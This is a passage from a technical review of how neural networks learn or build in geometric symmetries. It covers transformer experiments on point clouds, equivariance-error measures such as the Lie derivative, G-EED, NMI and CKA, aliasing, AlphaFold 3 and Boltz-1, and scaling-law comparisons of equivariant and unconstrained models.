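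If the network's architecture builds in the symmetry, so that every pose of an object has the same representation, then s = 1 and the eigenvalue 1 − s is zero. The average of 1/λ is then infinite and the error is zero. Perin and Deny confirmed this for images shifted sideways. A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions before the final layer had no error on the missing position, to numerical precision. One with an ordinary final layer did not generalise well, even though its earlier layers were equivariant to shifts. On rotated digits, the averaging network's errors were low but not zero.

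Simplicity bias in training mostly favours smooth functions, which give similar outputs for similar inputs. It need not favour the rule that rotation doesn't change the label, even though that rule is simple to state. An upside-down 4 may share more pixels with a 6 than with an upright 4, so a smooth function can easily misclassify it.

The theory assumes a fixed kernel, but in real networks the kernel changes as they learn features. The theory's predictions still tracked the errors of normally trained networks on rotated digits. Perin and Deny leave open whether other networks or training regimes could learn a symmetry from some classes and apply it to the rest.

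Data augmentation avoids the problem by transforming examples of every class, but its effect inside the network varies. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured equivariance layer by layer. Training a convolutional network on digits in all four quarter-turn orientations, instead of upright ones, raised equivariance only near the output and barely changed it in the early and middle layers. Random cropping of small photographs, which shifts their contents, increased the middle layers' equivariance to shifts. Narrower networks also learned more shift equivariance in those layers than wider ones, perhaps because they have less room to store separate features for each position.

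### The order in which transformers learn symmetries

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, asked which symmetries a transformer can learn from a limited number of augmented copies. A transformer is a network built around attention, which updates each element of the input with a weighted average over all the elements. Theirs was tiny, with about 51,000 weights and two blocks that each had one attention operation. Its inputs were point clouds, lists of points on the surface of a three-dimensional object. The architecture treated the points as an unordered set and had no other geometric symmetry built in.

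The two main datasets were ModelNet10, which contains objects in ten categories, and a synthetic set of five shapes: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. The five shapes differ in their holes, number of pieces and linkage. Stretching or shearing the space around them changes none of these properties, so the correct label is invariant under every transformation in the study. Without the synthetic set, a failure to learn invariance to shearing might only have meant that shearing had made the objects unrecognisable.

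| Transformations | Independent parameters | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling; translation; rotation, with or without reflection | 1; 3; 3 | Easiest |
| Rotation with translation; both with scaling | 6; 7 | Intermediate |
| Linear maps that preserve volume; all invertible linear maps; the latter with translation | 8; 9; 12 | Hardest |

The transformations in the first two rows preserve angles, and those in the last row generally do not. On the synthetic shapes, a few augmented copies of each example were enough for high accuracy and nearly invariant outputs under all the angle-preserving groups. The other groups needed many more copies and still gave worse results. The groups differed further on ModelNet10, where the transformer learned translation and scaling with the fewest copies, needed more for rotation, and had more trouble with combinations of these.

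A function that is exactly invariant to rotation and to translation is also invariant to the two combined, so the difficulty with combinations must come from learning. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest three reasons for this difficulty. A fixed number of random copies covers a six-parameter group much more thinly than a three-parameter one. The same attention layers have to meet several requirements at once. And if each invariance is only approximate, the errors can add up.

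They attribute the overall order to a match between transformers and angle-preserving symmetries. However, the groups that were harder to learn also had more parameters, so thin coverage could explain part of the difference between the last row and the others. Comparing groups of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

### Transformation sizes never seen in training

A network might do well on augmented test data just because training covered the same range. Santos-Escriche and colleagues therefore trained networks on small transformations of ModelNet10 objects and tested them on larger ones:

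| Transformation | Range in training | Unseen test range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Translation, in coordinate units | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Scaling | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

The objects' coordinates originally ran from −1 to 1, so the larger translations moved them well outside that range. For comparison, the researchers trained two other networks of about the same size, DeepSets and PointNet. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet also has small internal networks that can learn to put an object into a standard pose.

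All three networks handled unseen scales. On rotations, the transformer was only slightly less accurate than PointNet, although it has no components for choosing a pose. Every network did worst on translations. DeepSets' accuracy fell almost to chance on the larger translations, while the transformer was slightly more accurate than PointNet and its outputs changed less.

In a further test, the transformer predicted a property of small molecules. It again kept most of its accuracy outside the training range, though it was weakest on translation. Training on more augmented copies from the narrow range also improved its performance outside it. If the network had only memorised how to handle the training range, extra copies from that range should not have helped much beyond it.

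### How attention can produce the invariants

The attention score between points xᵢ and xⱼ has the form

xᵢᵀBxⱼ / √d

where B is the product of two learned matrices and d is a fixed number. An operation called softmax then turns each point's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the score. If B is the identity matrix or a multiple of it, the score is proportional to an inner product, which rotation leaves unchanged.

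For example, take the points u = (1, 0) and v = (2, 1), and ignore the factor √d. If B is the identity, u has a score of 1 with itself and 2 with v, which gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A quarter turn moves the points to (0, 1) and (−1, 2), and the scores are still 1 and 2. If B instead keeps only the horizontal coordinates, it gives the same scores as the identity before the turn, but afterwards both scores are 0 and the weights become 0.5 each.

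In transformers trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights on new objects hardly changed under rotation. This can happen even if B is not an exact multiple of the identity, because rotation only has to preserve the differences between a point's scores, and only for points that occur in the data. Adding the same number to all of a point's scores leaves its weights unchanged.

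Even when the attention weights are stable, the vectors they average still rotate with the input. In the example, 0.27u + 0.73v rotates too, so it is equivariant, and later layers have to convert such vectors into invariant numbers to make the output invariant. In transformers trained to predict the direction perpendicular to an object's surface, where the answer should rotate with the object, the attention weights were again nearly invariant. An exact guarantee would also require the learned matrices that produced the vectors to commute with every rotation, and they did not. On the test objects, the vectors still transformed approximately as they should.

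Translation needs a different computation, because shifting the points changes their inner products. A network can use relative coordinates instead. Subtracting the point (1, 0) from (4, 2) gives (3, 2), and after both points shift by (5, 5), subtracting (6, 5) from (9, 7) still gives (3, 2). Lippmann and Hamprecht describe how engineers build in translation invariance the same way, by giving a network only the positions of points relative to one another.

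A transformer can do this because each block adds the output of attention to its input, through what engineers call a residual connection. If attention returns the negative of a weighted average, the sum is

xᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

where the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each i. Shifting every point by t adds t to the first term and t to the average, so the two cancel. In the trained transformers, nearly all the attention often went to a single point, which stayed the same when the object moved. The attention output also pointed in a broadly opposite direction to the input, as subtraction requires. Santos-Escriche and colleagues then trained simplified transformers with only attention and normalisation. With residual connections these could solve the synthetic task and become translation-invariant, but without the connections they could not do both.

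The cancellation requires the weights to stay the same after the shift. Suppose the scores have the form c · xⱼ for a fixed vector c, so every point attends to whichever point lies furthest in the direction c. A shift adds the same amount, c · t, to every score, so softmax removes it. But if the score is xᵢᵀBxⱼ, the shift also adds tᵀBxⱼ, which differs from point to point and grows with the size of the shift. A transformer that had only approximately removed this term could work well on small shifts and fail on large ones. This may be why translation extrapolated worst.

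The main component for scaling is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a point's features and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The residual connection still carries the unnormalised features past this step. In the second block of the trained transformers, the attention output was much larger than those features, so the remaining dependence on scale had little effect. If the attention output has length 100 and the residual has length 1, doubling the object's size changes the sum by at most about 1 percent. Enlarging the object 50 times could change it by about half.

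These accounts rest on patterns in the activations and on separately trained, simplified networks. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave to future work the test of altering the proposed mechanisms inside a trained transformer to see whether its invariance breaks. On a small dataset of Tetris-like blocks, the results were similar with more attention operations per transformer block and with several ways of encoding position.

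### When to expect extrapolation

The example from the start of the report helps to explain how a few transformed copies can fix a network's behaviour far beyond them. The attention score of a point with itself, again ignoring √d, has the form

xᵀBx = ax² + 2bxy + cy²

Setting a = c = 1 and b = 0 gives x² + y², and setting a = c = 0 and b = 1 gives the shortcut 2xy. Attention can therefore compute either function equally easily, and training points on the line y = x fit both. If we add two copies of (1, 1), rotated by 10 and 20 degrees, with the same label, the three points give three independent equations for a, b and c, and the only solution is x² + y². A function of this form that is right at 45, 55 and 65 degrees is therefore right at every angle. With noisy labels, we would need more copies, or copies further apart, because a small error over a narrow range of angles can grow outside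 it.

A more flexible network could fit the same three points in countless other ways. A network is therefore most likely to extrapolate when a simple setting of its ordinary operations computes the invariant for the whole group and the augmented data exclude equally simple shortcuts. Attention on point coordinates meets the first condition for rotation. The networks in Perin and Deny's experiments received pixels, and their similarity measure had no simple setting that made all orientations of a digit equivalent. The training data also omitted a pose for an entire class, so a function that misclassified that pose could still fit all of that data.

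However, the transformer experiments support only limited extrapolation. They included scaling only up to a factor of two, and the proposed mechanism for scale should weaken as objects grow. They also used the same kinds of object throughout, varying only the size of the transformation. Some of the learned symmetry depends on cancellations that hold only for points like those in the data, so a transformer could handle an unseen rotation of a familiar shape and still break the symmetry on an unfamiliar shape.

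## Measuring how far a trained network breaks a symmetry

Almost every network that learns a symmetry from data breaks it slightly, so researchers measure by how much. The measures differ mainly in the size of the transformation they apply and the assumptions they rely on about the correct output. These choices determine which failures each measure misses.

### The Lie derivative

To test equivariance under rotation, we can rotate the input by a small angle t, run the network, rotate the output back and see whether it has changed. The Lie derivative is the rate of this change at t = 0:

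Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ₂(gₜ)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(gₜ)x)] at t = 0

Here gₜ is the rotation by t, ρ₁ is its action on inputs and ρ₂ is its action on outputs. If f is equivariant, the expression in brackets equals f(x) for every t, so the derivative is zero. Conversely, if the derivative is zero at every possible input, f is equivariant under all rotations, because a large rotation is made up of small ones. The test does not cover reflections, because small rotations cannot combine to produce one.

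For a function that should be invariant, the formula becomes simple. Rotating the point (x, y) moves it at the rate (−y, x), so by the chain rule

Lf = −y ∂f/∂x + x ∂f/∂y

For x² + y², this derivative is −2xy + 2xy = 0 everywhere. For the shortcut 2xy, it is 2x² − 2y², or 2r² cos 2θ in polar coordinates. This equals 4 at (√2, 0), but it is zero at every training point on the line y = x, because cos 2θ is zero there.

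Gruver and colleagues turn the Lie derivative into a single score, the local equivariance error (LEE):

LEE(f) = average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of outputs

On the training points, the LEE of 2xy is exactly 0, the same as for the correct rule. On each circle, 2xy peaks where the circle crosses the line y = x, and a smooth function is flat at its peak. Rotating (1, 1) by 5 degrees lowers 2xy only from 2 to 1.97, but rotating it by 45 degrees lowers 2xy to 0. The local test does detect some other shortcuts. For example, 2x² also fits all the training data, but its derivative with respect to the rotation angle is −4xy, which is −4 at (1, 1).

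Standard software can compute the derivative automatically, so the tester does not have to choose a step size. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the measure to test whether a network's behaviour depends on the sampling frequency of its input.

### Splitting the error between layers

The Lie derivative also shows where in a network the error arises. If layer h passes its output to layer f, then

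L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J (Lh)(x)

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). The error from h passes through J, which may enlarge or shrink it, and f adds an error of its own. Applying the rule repeatedly gives one term for each layer.

For example, suppose h turns (x, y) into the features (x², y²), and f adds them up. Rotation changes x² at the rate −2xy and y² at the rate 2xy. If we assume that the features should be invariant, these rates are the errors of h. They cancel when f adds them, so the network is invariant although its first layer is not. Terms from different layers can cancel in the same way, so their sizes may add up to more than the total error. The split also depends on how we assume the hidden features should transform. A different assumption moves error between the layers' terms but leaves the total unchanged.

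In the convolutional networks that Gruver and colleagues examined, much of the error came from downsampling layers, which reduce the resolution, and from nonlinear operations such as ReLU. In vision transformers, the first step, which cuts the image into patches, contributed the most. In one convolutional network, the error was divided among the layers in almost the same way for rotation and scaling as for shifts, even though convolution is designed only for shifts. This suggests a common cause, which Gruver and colleagues identify as aliasing.

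### Aliasing

A row of pixels can represent waves only up to one cycle per two pixels. If a layer produces a finer pattern, it appears in the pixels as a coarser one, which is called aliasing. Aliasing also causes the false stripes in images with too few pixels for their detail.

A layer that keeps every second pixel turns the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 into 1, 1, 1. If the image shifts by one pixel, the row becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the output becomes 0, 0, 0. No shift turns one output into the other, so the layer is not equivariant. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour before downsampling would give 0.5 everywhere in both cases. This removes the stripes, but the output no longer depends on their position.

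Nonlinear operations cause a less obvious problem. The row 1, 0, −1, 0 samples a wave that repeats every four pixels. Squaring the values gives 1, 0, 1, 0. If the wave moves by half a pixel, the samples become 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, and their squares are all 0.5. A later layer that takes the largest value would return 1 before the shift and 0.5 after it. Moving the wave by a whole pixel only moves the squares by one place, so a test that uses only whole-pixel shifts would find no error. Like squaring, ReLU creates finer waves than its input contains.

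Gruver and colleagues proved how much error aliasing causes. For a row of pixels shifted at unit speed, the squared Lie derivative is

(2π)² Σ Hₙ² (Alias(n) − n)²

where Hₙ is the strength of the wave with n cycles across the row and Alias(n) is the number of cycles that the pixels record. With eight pixels, a wave with seven cycles looks like a wave with one cycle that runs in the opposite direction, so Alias(7) = −1. If the true wave moves to the right, the recorded wave moves to the left, seven times as far. Waves that the pixels can represent contribute nothing to the sum.

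### The 2022 study of 410 image models

Gruver and colleagues measured the equivariance errors of 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models had lower errors under shifts, rotation and shearing. At a given accuracy, errors under shifts did not differ significantly between convolutional networks, transformers and a third family built from simpler layers. Many people had expected convolutional networks to have lower errors than transformers, because convolutional networks have built-in symmetry under shifts and owed much of their reputation to it.

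Adding a blur before downsampling reduced the equivariance error of one convolutional network, but larger models, larger datasets and better training methods reduced it more. One of these training methods relied on blending training images and pasting parts of them together, which has no obvious connection with shifts. Better training may have improved both equivariance and accuracy, so the correlation between them does not show that equivariance made the models accurate.

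In another test, a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on randomly rotated digits misclassified 1.14 percent of the test digits. Cohen and Welling's group-convolutional network misclassified 2.28 percent, and the best network in the comparison with built-in symmetry misclassified 0.68 percent.

The study also found an "equivariance gap". Models had higher equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still higher errors on two sets of medical images (tissue slides and photographs of retinas). The gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for transformers. A model's score on familiar images therefore overstates how well it will respect the symmetry on unfamiliar ones.

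Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that a classifier trained on shifted copies of its examples can be invariant to shifts of those patterns but not of others. By contrast, a classifier that uses only the strengths of the waves in an image, not their positions, is invariant to shifts of any pattern.

Bruintjes and colleagues found more equivariance in the intermediate layers of convolutional networks than in those of transformers, which partly conflicts with the larger study. They compared each feature map with the best match among the feature maps of the transformed image. Near the output, equivariance to shifts correlated almost perfectly with accuracy, as in the larger study. But they compared only six ImageNet models, and their measure allows features to switch channels, so the hidden-layer results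 of the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Small shifts in newer models

Azulay and Weiss found that a fixed one-pixel change altered the predictions of the convolutional networks of 2018 about 30 percent of the time. Later models improved, but Shifman and Weiss (2024) showed in *Lost in Translation* that the improvement depends on the measure. They tested DINOv2, a vision model trained on a very large image collection. Random one-pixel shifts changed its predicted label in 2.4 percent of cases. They also checked which of 1,300 images of the same class had the most similar internal representation. Random shifts changed this nearest image in 15 percent of cases, and for 38 percent of images at least one of the permitted one-pixel shifts changed it. This second test is strict, because several images of the same class may be almost equally similar.

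The shifts simulated a small turn of the camera, so one column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered. Guarantees of shift invariance usually cover only cyclic shifts, in which the column that leaves on one side reappears on the other. A convolutional network with such a guarantee still failed the nearest-image test for about 10 percent of images when an adversary chose the one-pixel shift.

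Shifman and Weiss reduced this sensitivity to small shifts without retraining the network, by canonicalising the position of the input. Their program scores every crop of a given size with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still has the highest score, so the network receives an identical input. With DINOv2, the share of images whose classification stayed the same under every one-pixel shift rose from 62 to 95 percent, while accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 percent.

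In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) instead removed the causes of aliasing from a vision transformer. Their network filters out high frequencies before each downsampling step. It also increases the resolution before each nonlinear operation, then filters the result and reduces the resolution again. It computes attention weights from sums over the whole image, which stay the same when the whole image shifts. They compared it with the original transformer and with one that chooses which pixels to keep when downsampling based on the image's content.

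| Transformer | Accuracy (%) | Same label after a whole-pixel shift (%) | Same label after a half-pixel shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| Content-based downsampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

The network with content-based downsampling is perfect on the whole-pixel shifts it was designed for and clearly worse on half-pixel shifts. A test using only whole-pixel shifts would have ranked it first. This comparison used only cyclic shifts, but the alias-free network was also more robust than similar models to realistic shifts.

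### Measuring over the whole orbit

Larger transformations can reveal failures that a local test misses. The measure of Kvinge and colleagues, called *G*-empirical equivariance deviation (G-EED), averages over a dataset D and a finite group G:

G-EED = (1/|D||G|) Σ Σ m(f(gx), g f̂(x)), summed over x in D and g in G

Here m measures the distance between outputs, and f̂(x) is the network's average output over all the transformations that should leave the output unchanged. This average covers the whole orbit if the output should be invariant, and equals f(x) if every transformation except the identity should change the output.

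Under quarter turns of (1, 1), the shortcut 2xy alternates between 2 and −2. These values average to 0, so the G-EED is 2 if m is the absolute difference. The G-EED therefore detects the shortcut from a training point, where the LEE is zero. But half turns leave 2xy unchanged, so the G-EED for half turns alone is zero.

The choice of m also affects the result. Kvinge and colleagues compared a rotation-equivariant network with an ordinary one trained on rotated digits. The equivariant network's internal representations were more invariant by Euclidean distance but less invariant by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Both scores were relative to how far apart the representations of different digits were, and the ordinary network may have spread different digits over a wider range of directions.

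For a continuous group, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, rotate each output back and use the standard deviation over the whole orbit as the measure. For 2xy at (1, 1), the outputs vary between −2 and 2 and their standard deviation is √2. Because the measure covers the whole orbit, it has the same value at (√2, 0).

Domina and colleagues applied it to a transformer that predicts the properties of groups of atoms and learns rotational symmetry from augmented data. The median ratio of the equivariance error to the model's total error was 10 percent for energy, 31 percent for forces and 26 percent for stress. The ratio was lowest for energy, the only one of the three that should be invariant.

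Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, ask how much of a model's loss comes from broken symmetry. For squared error, the loss splits exactly:

loss = error of the averaged prediction + variance of the predictions over the group

The averaged prediction is the mean over all rotations, with each output rotated back, so it is perfectly equivariant. For the shortcut 2xy at (1, 1), the correct answer is 2, but the shortcut's average over the circle is 0 and its variance is 2. The loss over all rotations is therefore 2² + 2 = 6. Averaging the predictions would remove only the variance, which is a third of that loss.

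Shen and colleagues measured this share during training on three molecular tasks. In models with 1 million to 400 million weights, it fell to 2 percent or less of the loss on held-out data within 1,000 to 10,000 steps. In a model that generates protein structures, the share later rose to about 6 percent at some noise levels. In a model that predicts forces, it fell to 0.1 percent, but with only 500 or 5,000 training examples, the equivariance error kept growing as training continued.

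These percentages look much smaller than those of Domina and colleagues, partly because these are based on squared errors. An equivariance error that is 10 percent as large as the total error accounts for about 1 percent of the squared loss. Both studies used held-out data similar to the training data, so their results do not show how large the errors would be on unfamiliar kinds of molecule.

Full orbits are less suitable for photographs. Gruver and colleagues point out that we don't necessarily want a classifier to give the same answer after the picture has moved by three quarters of its width. A local measure avoids penalising a network for changing its answer after such a large shift.

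### Insensitivity mistaken for invariance

In Kvinge and colleagues' experiments, untrained networks made more invariant predictions than trained ones, probably because they hardly responded to their input. But their internal representations were much less invariant than those of trained networks, as measured by the change under rotation divided by the average distance between different images.

A relative symmetry error depends on what the error is divided by. The function 100 + 2xy breaks rotation symmetry as much as 2xy does. At (√2, 0) its derivative with respect to the rotation angle is 4 and its output is 100, so the error is only 4 percent of the output. Adding a larger constant can make this ratio as small as we like, but it doesn't change the error relative to how much the outputs vary between inputs.

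The same effect can make equivariance errors misleading during training. In the atomic model of Domina and colleagues, the equivariance error for stress rose as the model learned, because the model's first predictions were close to zero. In another experiment, the same type of model had to learn a part of the electron density that varies rapidly with direction. Its equivariance error fell steadily, but only because it had failed to learn the task and was predicting zeros. Comparing the size of its predictions with that of the correct answers revealed the failure. Giving the model more detailed information about directions allowed it to learn the task.

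Training a network to lower its equivariance error can also make it insensitive. Moskalev and colleagues trained a digit classifier with an added loss term that penalised changes in its output when images were rotated by quarter turns. The equivariance error fell from 98.6 to 0.02, but accuracy also fell, from 94.0 to 87.9 percent. Their analysis of a linear network helps explain why. The penalty shrinks the network's response to the difference between an image and its rotated copy. Across a dataset, these differences point in many directions, so the network can become less responsive to every change in the input, including those that distinguish digits.

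### Tests that assume no hidden transformation

All the measures so far require the tester to specify how the output should transform. The task usually determines this for the final output, but not for hidden layers. In the earlier example, a quarter turn swaps the features x² and y². A tester who assumed the features should stay fixed would report an error, even though the swap is a simple rule.

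Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, propose tests that do not need this assumption. Let A be a layer's features for an input and B its features for the transformed input. If the layer is equivariant, B = ρ(g)A for some transformation ρ(g) that can be undone, so A determines B and B determines A. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how far this is true:

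NMI = 2I(A; B) / (H(A) + H(B))

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and I(A; B) is the reduction in uncertainty about A from knowing B. If A and B determine each other, no uncertainty remains, so I(A; B) = H(A) = H(B) and the NMI is 1. A value below 1 therefore rules out equivariance.

The test used two standard image filters on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels. The Laplacian filter is equivariant under quarter turns because it compares each pixel with its neighbours on all sides. The Sobel filter measures changes in brightness from left to right, so it is not equivariant under quarter turns.

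| Rotation | NMI, Laplacian | NMI, Sobel |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.0000 | 0.1954 |
| 180° | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 270° | 1.0000 | 0.1954 |

A half turn swaps left and right, so the Sobel responses change sign as well as position. The NMI is still 1 because this change is perfectly predictable. A test that accounted only for the change in position would report a large error. After a quarter turn, the filter measures the original image's top-to-bottom changes, and the left-to-right changes provide little information about them.

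An equivariant network must get a perfect score, but a perfect score does not show that the network follows the required rule. The shortcut 2xy has an NMI of 1 under quarter turns because each turn changes its sign, yet the task requires the output to stay fixed. Even a function that assigns each image a unique random number gets a perfect score, because the number identifies the image, which determines the rotated copy and therefore the copy's number.

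NMI also becomes useless when almost every input has a different output. If the layer returns the images unchanged, the NMI is 1, but shuffling the pairs at random leaves it at 1 because every image occurs exactly once. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore grouped the filter outputs into coarser categories. For the Laplacian, real pairs then shared 7.32 bits of information and shuffled pairs shared 0.82.

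The features of real networks are continuous and have many dimensions, so Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. They subtract the average features and then list the inner products between the features of every pair of inputs in a table K. A second table, K′, does the same for the transformed inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ K′ᵢⱼ²)

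If the transformation rotates or reflects the features, all the inner products stay the same and CKA is 1. A lower value rules out equivariance of this kind, but the features may still follow another predictable rule, since relabelling the outputs without losing any information can reduce CKA almost to its chance level.

They also compared CKA with a version of the local error on networks that process point clouds. This version divides the error by the size of the features. Lower values mean more equivariance in both columns:

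| Network | Relative local error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, without augmentation | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The local error ranked the equivariant network last because the measure assumed the wrong transformation for that network's features. It ranked the untrained network first because that network's features were nearly constant, like the output of 100 + 2xy. CKA avoids both mistakes because it assumes no particular rotation and removes the constant part before comparing features.

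However, CKA hardly responds to aliasing. When Schlesinger and colleagues downsampled the features of an equivariant network without blurring them first, the true equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, while CKA only moved from 0.9994 to 0.9995. Aliasing changed every feature a little but left the similarities between images almost unchanged.

### What each measure can rule out

| Measure | What a bad score shows | What a good score leaves possible |
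|---|---|---|
| Local equivariance error | The output breaks the assumed rule under small transformations | Failure under larger transformations; insensitivity |
| G-EED and orbit-averaged error | The output breaks the assumed rule somewhere on the tested orbits | Failure under transformations outside the chosen group; insensitivity |
| Share of the loss | Averaging over the group would noticeably reduce the loss | A large violation alongside even larger errors of other kinds |
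| NMI | No reversible rule links the original and transformed features | A reversible rule other than the required one |
| CKA | No rotation or reflection links the two sets of features | The wrong rotation or reflection; aliasing |

A bad score in the first two rows is evidence against the network only if the assumed rule is correct. For every measure, a good score applies only to the kind of input tested, and the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. The LEE of 2xy is 0 on the training points but 8 on points spread evenly around the circle through (1, 1), so even the local test detects the shortcut if it uses points off the line.

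Passing a test for one symmetry also doesn't show that a model obeys other laws. A model of atomic forces can rotate its predictions correctly and still fail to conserve energy, which would show up as an asymmetry in its Jacobian.

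## Built-in and learned symmetry as data and compute grow

An ordinary network trained on enough rotated examples can come close to rotation symmetry without any constraint on its weights. Lippmann and Hamprecht note that equivariant layers, which enforce the symmetry, often run slowly on hardware designed for large matrix multiplications and can be hard to tune. They connect the recent trend towards dropping built-in symmetry with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. If this claim holds for symmetry, large models may not need it built in.

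### AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1

AlphaFold 2, a version of Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, produced its structures with a module that was equivariant under rotation and translation. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that this is because a slightly rotated protein is the same molecule, but a computer represents it with an entirely different set of coordinates. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced this module with a diffusion model that works directly on atom coordinates and has no equivariant processing.

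AlphaFold 3 replaced its predecessor's equivariant module mostly for simplicity. Removing most of the old module's complexity had only a modest effect on accuracy. The module described each amino acid by its own coordinate frame and bond rotations, which became awkward once the system also had to handle DNA, ions and drug-like molecules. It also needed carefully tuned penalties to keep the chemistry plausible, whereas a diffusion model learns local geometry by removing small amounts of noise. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate on protein complexes than its predecessor, so high accuracy on this task does not require equivariance. Other parts of the system had changed too, so the comparison does not show that dropping equivariance helped.

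The task also requires little handling of rotation, because the main input is a sequence, which has no orientation, and the scoring accepts a correct structure in any pose. Rotation matters mainly during denoising, when the network has to handle partly noisy structures in every pose, so training rotates and shifts these structures at random.

*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso et al., 2025) reports a weakness in this approach, found while building an open model of similar design and accuracy. Training aligns the predicted structure with the true one before comparing them, so a network can get a nearly perfect score by always returning the right structure in one fixed pose. But generation repeatedly moves the noisy structure part of the way towards the prediction. Suppose a molecule has an oxygen atom at (1, 0) and a carbon atom at (−1, 0), and the network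 predicts the same molecule rotated by 180°. Moving each atom halfway to its predicted position puts both at (0, 0), which is unlike anything the network was trained on.

Boltz-1 prevents this by aligning each prediction with the current structure before moving the atoms. The alignment had a bigger effect on models trained on only part of the data. It made little difference to the final model, because that model's predictions were already close to the current pose. In this case, more data seems to have taught the network a behaviour that the loss did not require.

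### Which symmetries data can supply

Some symmetries are much easier to learn than others. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated how many transformed copies of each example a network would need. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, replacing slow quantum calculations. They assumed that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere, so covering all rotations takes about

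4π(4)² / (0.1)² ≈ 20,000 copies

Covering inversion, which reverses every coordinate, takes only one extra copy of each training example. But covering every ordering of 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30! copies, or about 10³², and covering translations through unlimited space would take infinitely many. Engineers who remove built-in symmetries therefore usually remove only rotation and inversion. The "unconstrained" networks for atoms and rigid bodies in this section are still built to ignore the order of their inputs.

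Bigi and colleagues trained PET, a model with up to 730 million weights whose architecture does not enforce rotational symmetry. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, the best equivariant model. On a dataset of molecules, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. PET needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and the researchers estimate that the total compute was similar.

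### Scaling with compute

A single benchmark score doesn't show which model would improve faster with more resources. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured this for four architectures, using up to 34 million molecular structures. For each architecture, they fitted the curve

error = F / C^γ

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. A larger exponent γ means that the error falls faster. The last column below follows from γ, since halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute.

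| Architecture | Geometric information it uses | γ | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | Relative positions, no rotation constraint | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Equivariant features with finer directional detail | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

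In these fits, the ratio between the first and last networks' errors grows by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. They conclude that engineers should not leave a model to learn symmetry on its own, especially at large scale.

However, the last three architectures all enforce rotation symmetry and their exponents still range from 0.173 to 0.403, so most of the spread must come from something else, probably how much geometric detail each network can represent. GemNet-OC scales better than EGNN although it uses only invariant quantities, and eSEN's exponent improved when the researchers gave it finer directional features. The unconstrained network was also basic, because ordinary transformers were unstable in their experiments. PET, which runs a transformer within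 each atom's neighbourhood, matched the architecture with the largest exponent in the table.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared two networks that were more alike, an ordinary transformer and one equivariant under rotation, translation and reflection. The task was to predict the motion of three to ten colliding rigid objects. Their fits were

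ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268,  equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the exponents overlap almost completely, at 0.213–0.284 and 0.212–0.267. The equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary transformer's throughout the tested range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and the gap did not clearly widen or narrow.

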